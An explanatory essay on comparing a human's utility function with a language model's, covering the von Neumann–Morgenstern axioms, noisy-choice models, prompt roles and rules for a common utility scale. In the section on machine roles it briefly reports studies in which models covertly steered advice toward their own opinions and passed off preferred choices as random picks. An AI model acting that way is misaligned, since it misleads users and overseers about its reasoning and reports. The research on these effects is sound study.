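# Comparing the utility function of a human with that of a machine

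## What a utility function says about a person or a machine

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that whenever an agent prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome has the higher number. An outcome is any state of affairs that an agent might prefer to another, from a cup of tea to a change in the law. The agent is whatever makes the choice, such as a person, a chess program or a chatbot. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to describe people. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should weigh the benefit that money brings rather than the money itself, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms.

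Researchers now fit utility functions to machines as well, mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The practical reason is that people delegate decisions to these models. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that people already use them to negotiate and to advise households on saving. Nobody can write down in advance a preference for every decision that will come up, so the model's output settles any tradeoff the instructions leave open. Comparing the model's utility function with the person's can help show whether the person would have settled it the same way and, if not, how far apart the two are. The numbers in a utility function mean less than they appear to, however, which limits what the comparison can show.

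### From a ranking to numbers

An agent might compare three plans for a town's library: close it, open it three days a week, or open it every day. The notation $A \preceq B$ means that the agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$. The agent's preferences must meet two conditions before anyone can assign numbers to the plans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states these conditions as axioms.

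- Completeness: for any two options, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.

Completeness seems harmless for library plans but much less so for mixed goods. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a view on whether two more people learning to read is better than two more people reaching the age of sixty. Whether completeness holds depends largely on what "preference" means. If it means a judgement about which option is better, the agent may not have one, but if it means whatever the agent picks, completeness holds automatically because the agent has to pick something. This matters for machines because most experiments on them use forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the options given. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues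 (2025) describe two states of the world to a language model, ask which it would prefer, and instruct it to reply only "A" or "B". The reply is weak evidence that the model had a preference before it was asked.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. An agent violates transitivity if it finds $B$ at least as good as $A$, and $C$ at least as good as $B$, yet strictly prefers $A$ to $C$. If this agent starts with $A$, it should be willing to swap $A$ for $B$, then $B$ for $C$, and then $C$ plus a small payment for $A$. It now holds what it started with, minus the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Not everyone finds this argument decisive. Someone might compare one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on looks, and end up with circular preferences without feeling foolish. Defenders of transitivity reply that the desirability of a fully described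 car does not depend on the car it is compared with.

If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can turn the ranking into numbers by scoring each option by how many options, itself included, it is at least as good as. For an agent who likes libraries, closure gets 1, three days gets 2 and every day gets 3. Conversely, if such numbers exist, the preferences must be complete and transitive.

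These numbers are ordinal, so they represent the order of an agent's preferences but not how much the agent prefers one option to another. The triples 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3000 are therefore equivalent. Averaging ordinal utilities is meaningless, as the Encyclopedia shows with an example. Suppose one coin toss yields options with utilities 2 and 4, and another yields options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss seems better. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now seems better.

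### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The extra information comes from lotteries, which are options that yield one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. The lottery $\{pA, (1-p)B\}$ yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over all lotteries, including those whose prizes are other lotteries. They added two axioms.

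- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, there is some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $B$ for certain and the lottery $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$.
- Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for any third option $C$ and any $p$.

Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it for a modest gain. Many people feel that no probability of death is acceptable for ten dollars, but the Encyclopedia replies that the same people will cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence, the axiom people most famously violate in experiments, requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them.

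The theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that lottery $L$ yields outcome $o_k$.

The proof also shows how to measure an agent's utilities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent finds every other outcome exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if each prize in a lottery is replaced with its matching gamble. The lottery then becomes a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the total chance of the best is $\sum_k p_k\,u(o_k)$. Because the agent prefers a higher chance of the best, it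 ranks lotteries by that sum.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Any other two numbers would have worked, provided the best outcome got the larger one, and the other utilities would have changed to match. If $u$ represents the agent's preferences in this way, then so does $u' = au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. This change of scale is called a positive affine transformation. It can change the zero and the unit, but it preserves ratios of differences, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. If the temperature gap between Monday and Tuesday is twice the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday on one scale, it is twice on the other too.

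### A person and a machine with three outcomes

Let a person's utilities for the library plans be 0, 6 and 10, and a machine's be 0, 20 and 100.

| Plan | Person, $u$ | Machine, $u$ | Person, $5u-2$ | Machine, $3u+7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it | 0 | 0 | −2 | 7 |
| Three days a week | 6 | 20 | 28 | 67 |
| Every day | 10 | 100 | 48 | 307 |
| Chance of daily opening that matches three days | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

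It is meaningless to say that the machine cares ten times as much about daily opening as the person does, or that keeping the library open three days a week is worth more to the machine (20) than to the person (6). Dividing all the machine's utilities by 100 would make the person seem to care more, without changing any of the machine's choices. Even two people with identical preferences over every lottery need not feel equally strongly. One might be delighted with the best option while the other considers it only the least bad.

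The last row of the table is another matter. The person is indifferent between three days for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of daily opening and a 40% chance of closure, because $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The machine is indifferent at 20%, because $0.2 \times 100 = 20$. In general the break-even chance is

$$p = \frac{u(\text{middle}) - u(\text{worst})}{u(\text{best}) - u(\text{worst})},$$

and in this fraction any added constant cancels in the subtractions and any multiplier cancels in the division. The rescaled columns look nothing like the originals and yield the same 60% and 20%.

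The person and the machine rank the three plans identically but choose differently when offered some gambles, which a questionnaire asking only for rankings would not reveal. If both are offered a choice between three days for certain and a 40% chance of daily opening, with closure otherwise, the person takes the certain option (6 against 4) and the machine takes the gamble (40 against 20). They choose differently whenever the chance of daily opening is between 20% and 60%, and make the same choice outside that range.

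Provided the axioms hold, we can also use the two percentages to predict how the person and the machine would judge lotteries neither has been offered. The person would find a coin toss between three days and every day as good as an 80% chance of daily opening with closure otherwise. The machine would find the same coin toss only as good as a 60% chance of daily opening.

The example does not give the size of the disagreement in units that both agents share. Rescaling both utility functions to run from 0 to 10 would put the middle plan at 6 for the person and 2 for the machine, but this is only one possible choice of common unit.

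### When the choices are noisy

A person can give different answers to the same question on different days. A language model may change its answer when the order of the two options is swapped, which is why Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the replies. The researcher therefore gets a frequency, such as 80% for $x$ over $y$, which a bare ranking cannot represent.

The standard remedy is a random utility model, in which choices follow utility plus random noise, so that larger differences in utility give more consistent choices. Two versions do nearly all the work. In the Thurstone version, which Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of each outcome is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws for $x$ and $y$ are independent, the probability that the agent chooses $x$ is

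$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In the logit version, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose merit is that the formula comes out clean:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(x)}+e^{u(y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

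When two outcomes have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen in both versions. With both Thurstone variances equal to 1, a utility gap of 1 gives the preferred outcome a 76% chance in the Thurstone version and 73% in the logit, and a gap of 2 gives 92% and 88%. The curves are close enough that the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. One difference matters, though, because the Thurstone model can give each outcome its own variance, so an outcome that draws erratic answers gets a wide spread instead of a distorted mean.

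Noise also sets the unit of utility. If the logit noise has scale $\tau$, the choice probability depends only on $(u(x)-u(y))/\tau$, so doubling both the utilities and the noise scale leaves every choice probability unchanged. An agent that starts to answer more erratically, with no change in what it prefers, will therefore have smaller fitted utilities. The zero is still arbitrary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that preference data alone do not determine a unique function unless the value of some reference option is already known.

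Utilities from noisy choices and utilities from lotteries thus measure different things. The person's 6 in the library example came from a gamble. If it were a logit utility, it would mean that the person picks three days over closure about 399 times in 400, which describes how consistently they choose and not how they feel about risk. The two scales may agree for a given agent, but the fitting procedure doesn't ensure this, so someone has to check.

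For language models the logit formula has an odd status. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token it could produce next, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly a logit random utility model with noise of scale $\tau$. When the model must answer with the single token "A" or "B", the gap between the two scores corresponds to the utility gap. A researcher can read this gap directly after a single question if the model's internals are accessible, but has to infer a human's utility gap from many choices.

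This is convenient, but it proves little about preferences. The same formula governs every token the model produces, including the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon" in a sentence about the capital of France, which nobody would call a preference. Buchanan and Foster get from scores to utilities by assuming that the scores are a positive affine transformation of an underlying utility, with the same multiplier for every prompt. They say that the preference axioms are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" and need separate tests.

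### Four things that go by the name of utility

So far "utility" has meant a summary of choices. The word has at least three other uses in this field, and some bad inferences come from confusing these meanings.

A machine's utility function can be an objective that somebody has written into the system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and a cost function and searches for the sequence of moves that minimises that function. A researcher can read the function in the code, and the program does calculate with it. But the written function can differ from the one that best summarises the planner's choices. A planner that runs out of time will return some poor routes, and a researcher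 who saw only its routes would infer a somewhat different objective.

A training reward is distinct from a system's own utility function. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score from a reward function, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chatbots, the score often comes from a reward model. Human labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the logit formula above to the comparisons, as Zeng and colleagues explain. The resulting utility function summarises the labellers' choices rather than the chatbot's. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating reward models with a language model's own values. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet humans pursue goals of their own, and a system that training has selected for high reward may likewise end up with goals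 only indirectly linked to reward. Determining whether a particular system has done so requires empirical evidence beyond its reward function.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists value, objective, loss and reward functions together as AI's equivalents of utility functions. This grouping is reasonable for the mathematics of maximisation, but it can mislead in a comparison with a person, because readers could treat a person's inferred preferences and a machine's training signal as the same sort of thing.

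A utility function that describes a person's choices does not necessarily measure their well-being. Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain, but economists later used it for the weight of an outcome in decisions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call these experienced utility and decision utility, and illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One toaster works normally and the other gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so the toasters have equal decision utility even though only one causes pain.

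Ordinary memory produces milder versions of the same thing. Kahneman and colleagues report a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was unpleasant, though for many less painful than the moments before it, and the patients who had it rated the whole procedure as less bad. In related experiments, people generally chose to repeat the episode they remembered more favourably, so their choices did not minimise the discomfort they actually felt.

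Choices between lotteries do not show that utility measures a person's well-being. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks philosophers and economists should stop using "utility" to mean a person's good, and he cites a point that Kenneth Arrow made in 1951. Squaring the person's library utilities of 0, 6 and 10 gives 0, 36 and 100. The person's choices are just as consistent with maximising the expected square root of these new numbers: $0.6 \times \sqrt{100} = \sqrt{36}$. The rule is simplest to state on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, but that is no evidence that the scale measures how good each outcome is for the person. The 60% might reflect how much the person would enjoy a three-day library, a dislike of gambling with libraries, or both.

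The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, and held that these utilities express how important people's needs and interests are to them. Broome replies that Harsanyi read this meaning into the word "utility", but adds that Harsanyi's own work contains a better argument for the conclusion. The step from choices to well-being is contentious even for people, who can at least report how they feel, so a utility function fitted to a language model's answers is no evidence about whether anything is good or bad for the model.

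### What a good fit leaves open

The theorem guarantees that an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. It does not show that the agent has a utility function somewhere inside and consults it, even if one set of numbers reproduces nearly every choice. Economists have long been content with the "as if" claim. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts this behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences, with a mentalistic one, on which they are psychologically real. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) argues that such theorems cannot by themselves establish what an agent really believes and desires.

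A program could store three answers: opening three days is better than closure, opening every day is better than closure, and opening every day is better than opening three days. A utility function fits its choices perfectly, even though the program contains no utilities, compares no quantities and maximises nothing.

Researchers can look inside machines in a way they mostly cannot with people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural analysis, which studies a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic analysis, which examines its internal computations. Fitting a utility function to answers is behavioural analysis. Mazeika and colleagues go further and report internal representations of utility in language models, which is the right kind of evidence for a stronger claim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious. It advises treating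 tests of whether a language model's choices obey the axioms as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function in the sense that welfare economics needs, because the results shift with the prompt, the model version and the subject matter.

The distinction matters for predicting choices outside the original questions. If an agent weighs outcomes by some internal quantity, its utilities for three library plans are a reasonable guide to how it will treat a gamble among them. The program with three stored answers fits those utilities just as well, but it has no answer for a gamble or a fourth plan.

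## Setting the same questions and a common scale for both

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to decide whose preferences will represent the human side, what role the machine will answer in, which outcomes to ask about, and what unit to report the results in. These decisions can affect the result more than the data do.

### Whose preferences

The most direct choice is to compare the machine with one person, such as the user it will act for. But one person gives few answers, and people don't report their own preferences reliably. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes experiments in which men said which of two photographed women they preferred, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many of the men readily gave reasons for preferring the woman they had not chosen.

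Averaging over a population smooths out such noise. Hibbard proposes building an AI system's utility function from an average. Each person rates a possible future between 0 and 1, and the system maximises the average rating. But an average can misdescribe everybody. Suppose half the residents of a town always choose a park over a clinic and the other half always choose the clinic. Their pooled answers split 50–50, so the logit formula returns equal utilities, as it would for a single resident who is indifferent. A machine that always chose the park would differ greatly from this average human but agree perfectly with half the town. Averaging also assumes that a rating of 0.7 represents the same utility for every resident. Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding such ratings, but still does so because a powerful system that served only one person would make that person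 a dictator.

Perhaps the target should be what people want on reflection, which may differ from what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that work from people's stated preferences with agents that work from their past choices. When the two conflicted, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude was significantly more likely to follow the stated preference than one built on OpenAI's GPT. How well an agent appears to match a person can therefore depend on which of the two is counted as the person's preference.

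Even a careful measurement of one person may not carry over to another setting. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people played a game about racing to develop AI, and their previously measured attitudes to risk had essentially no association with how often they chose the unsafe option. If the machine is going to make a certain kind of decision for someone, the safest human benchmark is that person's own choices in decisions of the same kind. A study of a population should fit a utility function to each person separately before averaging, so that a group with opposing preferences isn't mistaken for an indifferent one.

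### Three roles for the machine

A language model can answer a preference question for itself, as an adviser to a user, or in imitation of a person. The wording of the prompt determines which of these it does, sometimes without the researcher noticing.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) shows a model two observations about the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" This question asks for the model's own preference, whereas an adviser prompt describes a user's situation and asks what the user should do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which reports that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, uses a separate prompt for each. One asks the model which of two positions it would take if it had to choose, and the other describes the user's circumstances and asks for advice.

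The same model can give very different answers when it makes a decision itself and when it advises a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of £97 to give to charity, some of them after chatting with a language model. When asked directly to make this decision, the model gave away the full £97 in all 20 queries. In its conversations with real people, it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers (£35.90). It also gave away the full £97 when a direct query cast it as an adviser, so a one-line adviser prompt would have overstated its average recommendation in real conversations by about £60.

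Changing the verb in a question can also change a model's answer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put questions about 42 kinds of brand to 102 models. The models mostly answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe, and Brooks when asked to recommend one. Compared with "name", the most common answer changed in 6 categories under "choose", in 16 under "recommend", and in 26 when the model first recommended brands and then had to state which it would pick. Asking for a name presumably measures which brand the model recalls first, which is hardly a preference. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model only because they used different verbs.

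The roles also affect each other. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their preferences among leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to choose one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented these picks as random. A utility function fitted to a model's advice may therefore mix what the model predicts is good for the user with what it would choose for itself. Giving the model the same pairs in both roles, in separate conversations, gives some idea of how much each contributes.

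*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) has models play survey respondents choosing between lotteries, fits a standard formula for risk aversion to the simulated choices, and checks the result against real people's choices. This is a sound way to measure how well a model predicts people, but not what the model itself prefers. If the prompt tells a model to answer as a cautious retired nurse, a good answer is whatever such a nurse would probably choose, and the fitted utility function describes the model's prediction of her. If the prompt describes a professional gambler instead, the function changes even though the model is the same. A model with strong preferences of its own could therefore give the same answers as a model with none.

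A difference between a model's answers and a person's is a disagreement only if the model is answering for itself. If the model is imitating that person, the difference is a forecasting error, which better information about the person might fix. Even a perfect imitation is no evidence of shared values, because a model can predict a person's choices without sharing the preferences behind them.

Researchers sometimes treat a persona's choices as the model's own. *Humans Are More Diverse* warns against this for risk attitudes. Instructing a model in the prompt to adopt a risk persona strongly affected its play, but the effect did not show that the model had a risk preference comparable to the one measured in people. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites several other studies in which personas substantially changed the preferences that models expressed.

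Even a model asked to answer "for itself" is playing a part to some extent. Every prompt in *Advising or Convincing?*, for example, begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The practical reason for using this default character is that it is the one most users meet, so its choices are the ones worth comparing with theirs.

### Outcomes that mean the same to both

The same wording can describe different outcomes for a person and a model. "You receive $5,000" might mean three months' rent to a person. A language model usually has no bank account and nothing to buy for itself, and it is unclear whether "you" refers to the current conversation, the model's stored parameters, or the company that runs it. "You are shut down" is even harder to compare, because for a model it might mean the end of one conversation, withdrawal from public use, or the deletion of every copy. The closest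 human counterpart is death, or possibly sleep. If a model accepts shutdown to spare a stranger a small injury, we don't know which of these it has accepted, so we have no human answer to compare with its choice.

The charity experiment has a subtler mismatch, because the people's decisions had real financial consequences and the model had no money to lose. The model's £97 donation therefore does not show that it is more generous than a person who gave £36.

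One remedy is to ask only about states of the world in which neither party has a personal stake, as *Incoherent Values?* does. Another is to replace "you" with a third party, so that a named family receives the $5,000. Researchers can also ask both the person and the model what they think each outcome involves, and drop the items on which they differ. But much of what people care about concerns themselves and those close to them, and a list without personal stakes leaves that out.

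Some outcomes have no human counterpart. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures which kinds of question models prefer to answer. Nearly all of the 20 models liked questions about leisure best, and all of them ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements low. The gap between top and bottom was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that a model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time. A help-desk worker could be offered the same choice, but that person gets tired, is paid and goes home after work, so the answers wouldn't be comparable. These preferences are informative about the machine but don't belong in a comparison with humans.

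### The missing "outside thing"

Even after the human and the machine have answered the same questions in suitable roles, and each has a fitted utility function, one set of numbers cannot be meaningfully subtracted from the other, because each has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about the same problem in comparing utilities between people.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected to a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise concerns how one individual ranks different uses of money, but the conclusion compares two individuals. We can find out whether A prefers tea to coffee by asking A or watching A choose, but Robbins saw no observation that would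 settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Measuring their blood, he wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Likewise, a researcher who reads a language model's internal scores to many decimal places has measured only the scores, not satisfaction.

Robbins objected when economists presented the convention that people are equally capable of satisfaction as a scientific finding. He did not object to using that convention for taxation, or to comparing the order of people's preferences.

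Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thought that this scepticism went too far. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most, and usually has a reasonable idea. Harsanyi explains how such a judgement could be true or false. Let $A_i$ be everything available to person $i$ in some situation, and let $R_i$ be the facts about $i$'s genes, education and experience that explain $i$'s tastes. Then

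$$U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where $V$ expresses psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Differences between people enter only through $R_i$. We know $V$ very imperfectly, so we make mistakes, especially about people from unfamiliar backgrounds, but a judgement that can be mistaken is not thereby meaningless.

I find this a decent reply on behalf of the ticket-giver, and a much weaker one for machines.

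The function $V$ is common to everyone because human beings share a psychology, but nobody has described psychological laws that cover both a retired teacher and a language model. Harsanyi admits that comparisons may become impossible even between people, for instance when one person claims to greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that another does not enjoy, and a language model surely differs from us more than that art lover does.

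If a person and a chatbot agree on whose preference is stronger, their agreement proves little. Narens and Luce (1983) show why in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*. Suppose Ann knows how Bob ranks his outcomes. She invents a utility scale for him that fits this ranking, and uses it to list which of her preferences are stronger than which of his. Bob accepts her list and works out the scale for her that would fit it. They now agree on every comparison, but they would have agreed just as completely if Ann had started from any of countless other scales. A chatbot trained to be agreeable could easily accept a person's list as Bob accepts Ann's.

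Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we seem to lack any "outside thing" that two people can both measure to find how their units of utility are related. By contrast, we can relate the scales of two thermometers with different markings by dipping both in the same water.

### Choosing a unit by rule

Without an outside thing, one can adopt a rule that fixes the zero and the unit of each utility function. Such a rule is called a normalisation. To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that a town has an empty site, and that a person and a machine assign these utilities to four uses of it:

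| Outcome | Person | Machine | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Park | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.35** |
| 2. Clinic | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 2.12 |
| 3. School | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4. Leave it empty | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Range normalisation sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Both columns already have this form, so we add them, and the clinic wins by 1.05 to 1.

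Variance normalisation gives both functions the same spread. The person's utilities have a mean of 0.2625 and a standard deviation of 0.426, and the machine's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each function by its standard deviation multiplies the person's numbers by 2.35 and the machine's by 2. The park now scores 2.35, and the clinic scores $0.05 \times 2.35 + 2 = 2.12$, so the park wins. (Subtracting the means as well would lower every total by the same amount.)

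More generally, if we multiply the person's utilities by $a$ and the machine's by $b$, the park scores $a$ and the clinic scores $0.05a + b$, so the park wins whenever $b$ is less than $0.95a$. The clinic wins under range normalisation, which sets $b = a$, and the park wins under variance normalisation, which sets $b = 0.85a$, even though neither party's preferences have changed.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, argues for normalising by variance. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same as for comparing a human with a machine. The aim is to give each theory an "equal say". Range normalisation uses only the two extremes, so it gives too much influence to any theory that puts almost everything into two classes. For example, someone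 might be 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If the ranges are equalised, a single lie counts as heavily as those ten billion lives, so the person may not lie to a murderer at the door to save their own family. The machine in our example also puts almost everything into two classes, so variance normalisation reduces its influence.

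Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer a geometric argument. They treat the utilities of $n$ outcomes as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. The points at which all outcomes have equal utility form a line, and a utility function on that line has no influence on any decision. They therefore measure a function's "say" by its distance from the line. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, equal distances mean equal variances. Measuring distance by the largest single coordinate difference gives range normalisation instead. The choice of rule therefore depends on the choice of distance, and they accept that the ordinary one isn't obviously correct here.

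In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports on work with the same three researchers and is less impressed by variance, because it changes with irrelevant detail. Suppose we list the park twice, once with green benches and once with brown, and neither party cares about benches. The variances change, and the clinic now wins by 2.14 to 2.07. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation, and Armstrong is somewhat surprised to find that this "dumbest" of the rules has the best formal properties.

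But range normalisation also has a weakness, since one extreme item can change the whole scale. If we add a casino, which the machine rates at −1 and the person at 0, the machine's range doubles, its other preferences count for half as much, and the park wins by 1 to 0.55. A researcher who includes one item about shutting the machine down may therefore unintentionally shrink all of its other preferences.

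Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option by the probability, before any evidence, that the decision-maker would face it. If the two parks split the weight that one park would have had, the duplicate does no harm. This is sensible for one decision-maker, but a person and a chatbot face different decisions, so someone would have to choose whose weights to use.

A third approach uses a shared good, something both parties value, as the unit. Suppose the person gives a fixed donation to flood relief a utility of 0.1 and the machine gives it 0.2. Counting the donation as one unit for both means multiplying the person's utilities by 10 and the machine's by 5, so the park has the higher total, 10 to 5.5. If the machine had valued the donation at only 0.05, its multiplier would have been 20 and the clinic would have had the higher total, 20.5 to 10. The less a party values the shared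 good, the more weight its other preferences get. Commenters on Armstrong's essay discuss using a dollar as the shared good and run into this problem with theories under which dollars don't matter. One suggests a broad basket of resources instead. For a language model, money is an especially poor choice, for the same reasons that made "you receive $5,000" a poor outcome.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for normalising. Normalised utilities resemble one vote each, and they stop anyone from getting their way by reporting enormous numbers. These are good reasons when the parties are citizens or claimants, but it is less clear that a chatbot is owed a vote on what its user wants. When the purpose is only to describe how the human and the machine differ, normalisation is a convention for display. Since the normalisation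 rules disagree, it is best to report the result under several of them, because a difference that appears under only one rule is mostly a product of that rule.

### When a common unit exists

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, August 2026) gives a general account of what outside thing could set the common scale. It begins with an easy case, in which everyone's utility equals the amount of some good they have plus a term that depends on other things. One more unit of the good then adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, whatever their circumstances, so the good serves as a common measure.

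They extend this to goods that need not physically exist. Let $\varphi_t$ be a rule that takes any situation $x$ and returns the situation with $t$ more units of something. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding $s$ units and then $t$ must come to the same as adding $s + t$ at once. The rule counts as a unit for a utility function $u$ if

$$u(\varphi_t(x)) = u(x) + t$$

for every situation $x$ and every feasible $t$. Two utility functions are comparable if a single rule is a unit for both. Because we can define the rule without mentioning anyone's preferences, it is external to both parties, as Luce and Raiffa wanted.

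Subject to a regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, from every starting point, some small change raises every party's utility at a rate of exactly 1. This condition can be checked using the gradient of each party's utility function, which lists how fast utility rises as each feature of the situation changes. At every starting point, there must be no set of weights adding up to 1 (negative weights allowed) that makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero. Equivalently, the zero vector must not lie in the affine hull of the gradients.

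Two utility functions may have no common unit, as when two people have the same preferences but one's utility function is the cube of the other's. Measuring in money can also fail to provide one. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is. Caradonna and Raines describe three households with different tastes and two taxes that raise the same revenue. Adding up the households' amounts makes one tax look better, but the amounts fail the test for a common unit. Their logarithms pass, and adding those makes the other tax look better.

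The test is easy to pass for a person and a machine that both maximise expected utility. We may rescale each function, and we need only a shift in probability that both prefer. Such a shift exists unless their preferences are exactly opposed or one of them is indifferent to everything.

A common unit is hard to choose because there are usually many shifts in probability that could define it. Suppose we have a lottery over the four uses of the town's site, and we move some probability from leaving it empty to building the clinic. Per unit of probability, the person gains 0.05 and the machine gains 1. If this shift defines the unit, we divide each function by its gain, so the person's utilities grow twentyfold, the machine's stay the same, and the park wins by 20 to 2.

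Alternatively, we could move the probability of leaving the site empty to the park and the school in equal shares. Each party then gains 0.5, so both functions double and the clinic wins by 2.1 to 2, as under range normalisation. A split of 46% to the park and 54% to the school reproduces variance normalisation. We can get any ratio of weights by varying the split, and every ratio passes the test.

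Another way to set a common unit starts with an outcome that is worst for everyone. Shifting probability away from that outcome, so that the chances of all the others in a lottery grow by the same factor, counts as an equal gain for both parties. The comparable utilities are then the logarithms of the original ones, and adding them ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the originals. This method picks the clinic, because at least one party rates every other use of the site at zero, which makes the product zero.

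Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a sufficiently varied group of expected-utility maximisers, the only possible units are shifts, stretches and combinations of the two. This rules out many options for a society, but it doesn't help when comparing one human with one machine. The proof requires more parties than the lotteries have dimensions, which means four parties for lotteries over four outcomes, and never fewer than three.

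Their theory shows when two utility functions can consistently be treated as sharing a unit, and they say plainly that it does not measure what anyone feels. If several units are consistent, they hold that the choice between them must be made on further economic or moral grounds. Robbins would probably have recognised this as a more mathematical version of his own position.

### What needs a common unit

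Much of the comparison doesn't need a common scale. We can compare rankings without one, as Robbins allowed. For example, the park is the person's first choice but ties for last in the machine's ranking. We can also reach some joint verdicts. The clinic is better than the school for the person and equally good for the machine, so it ranks higher overall whatever positive weights we give the two.

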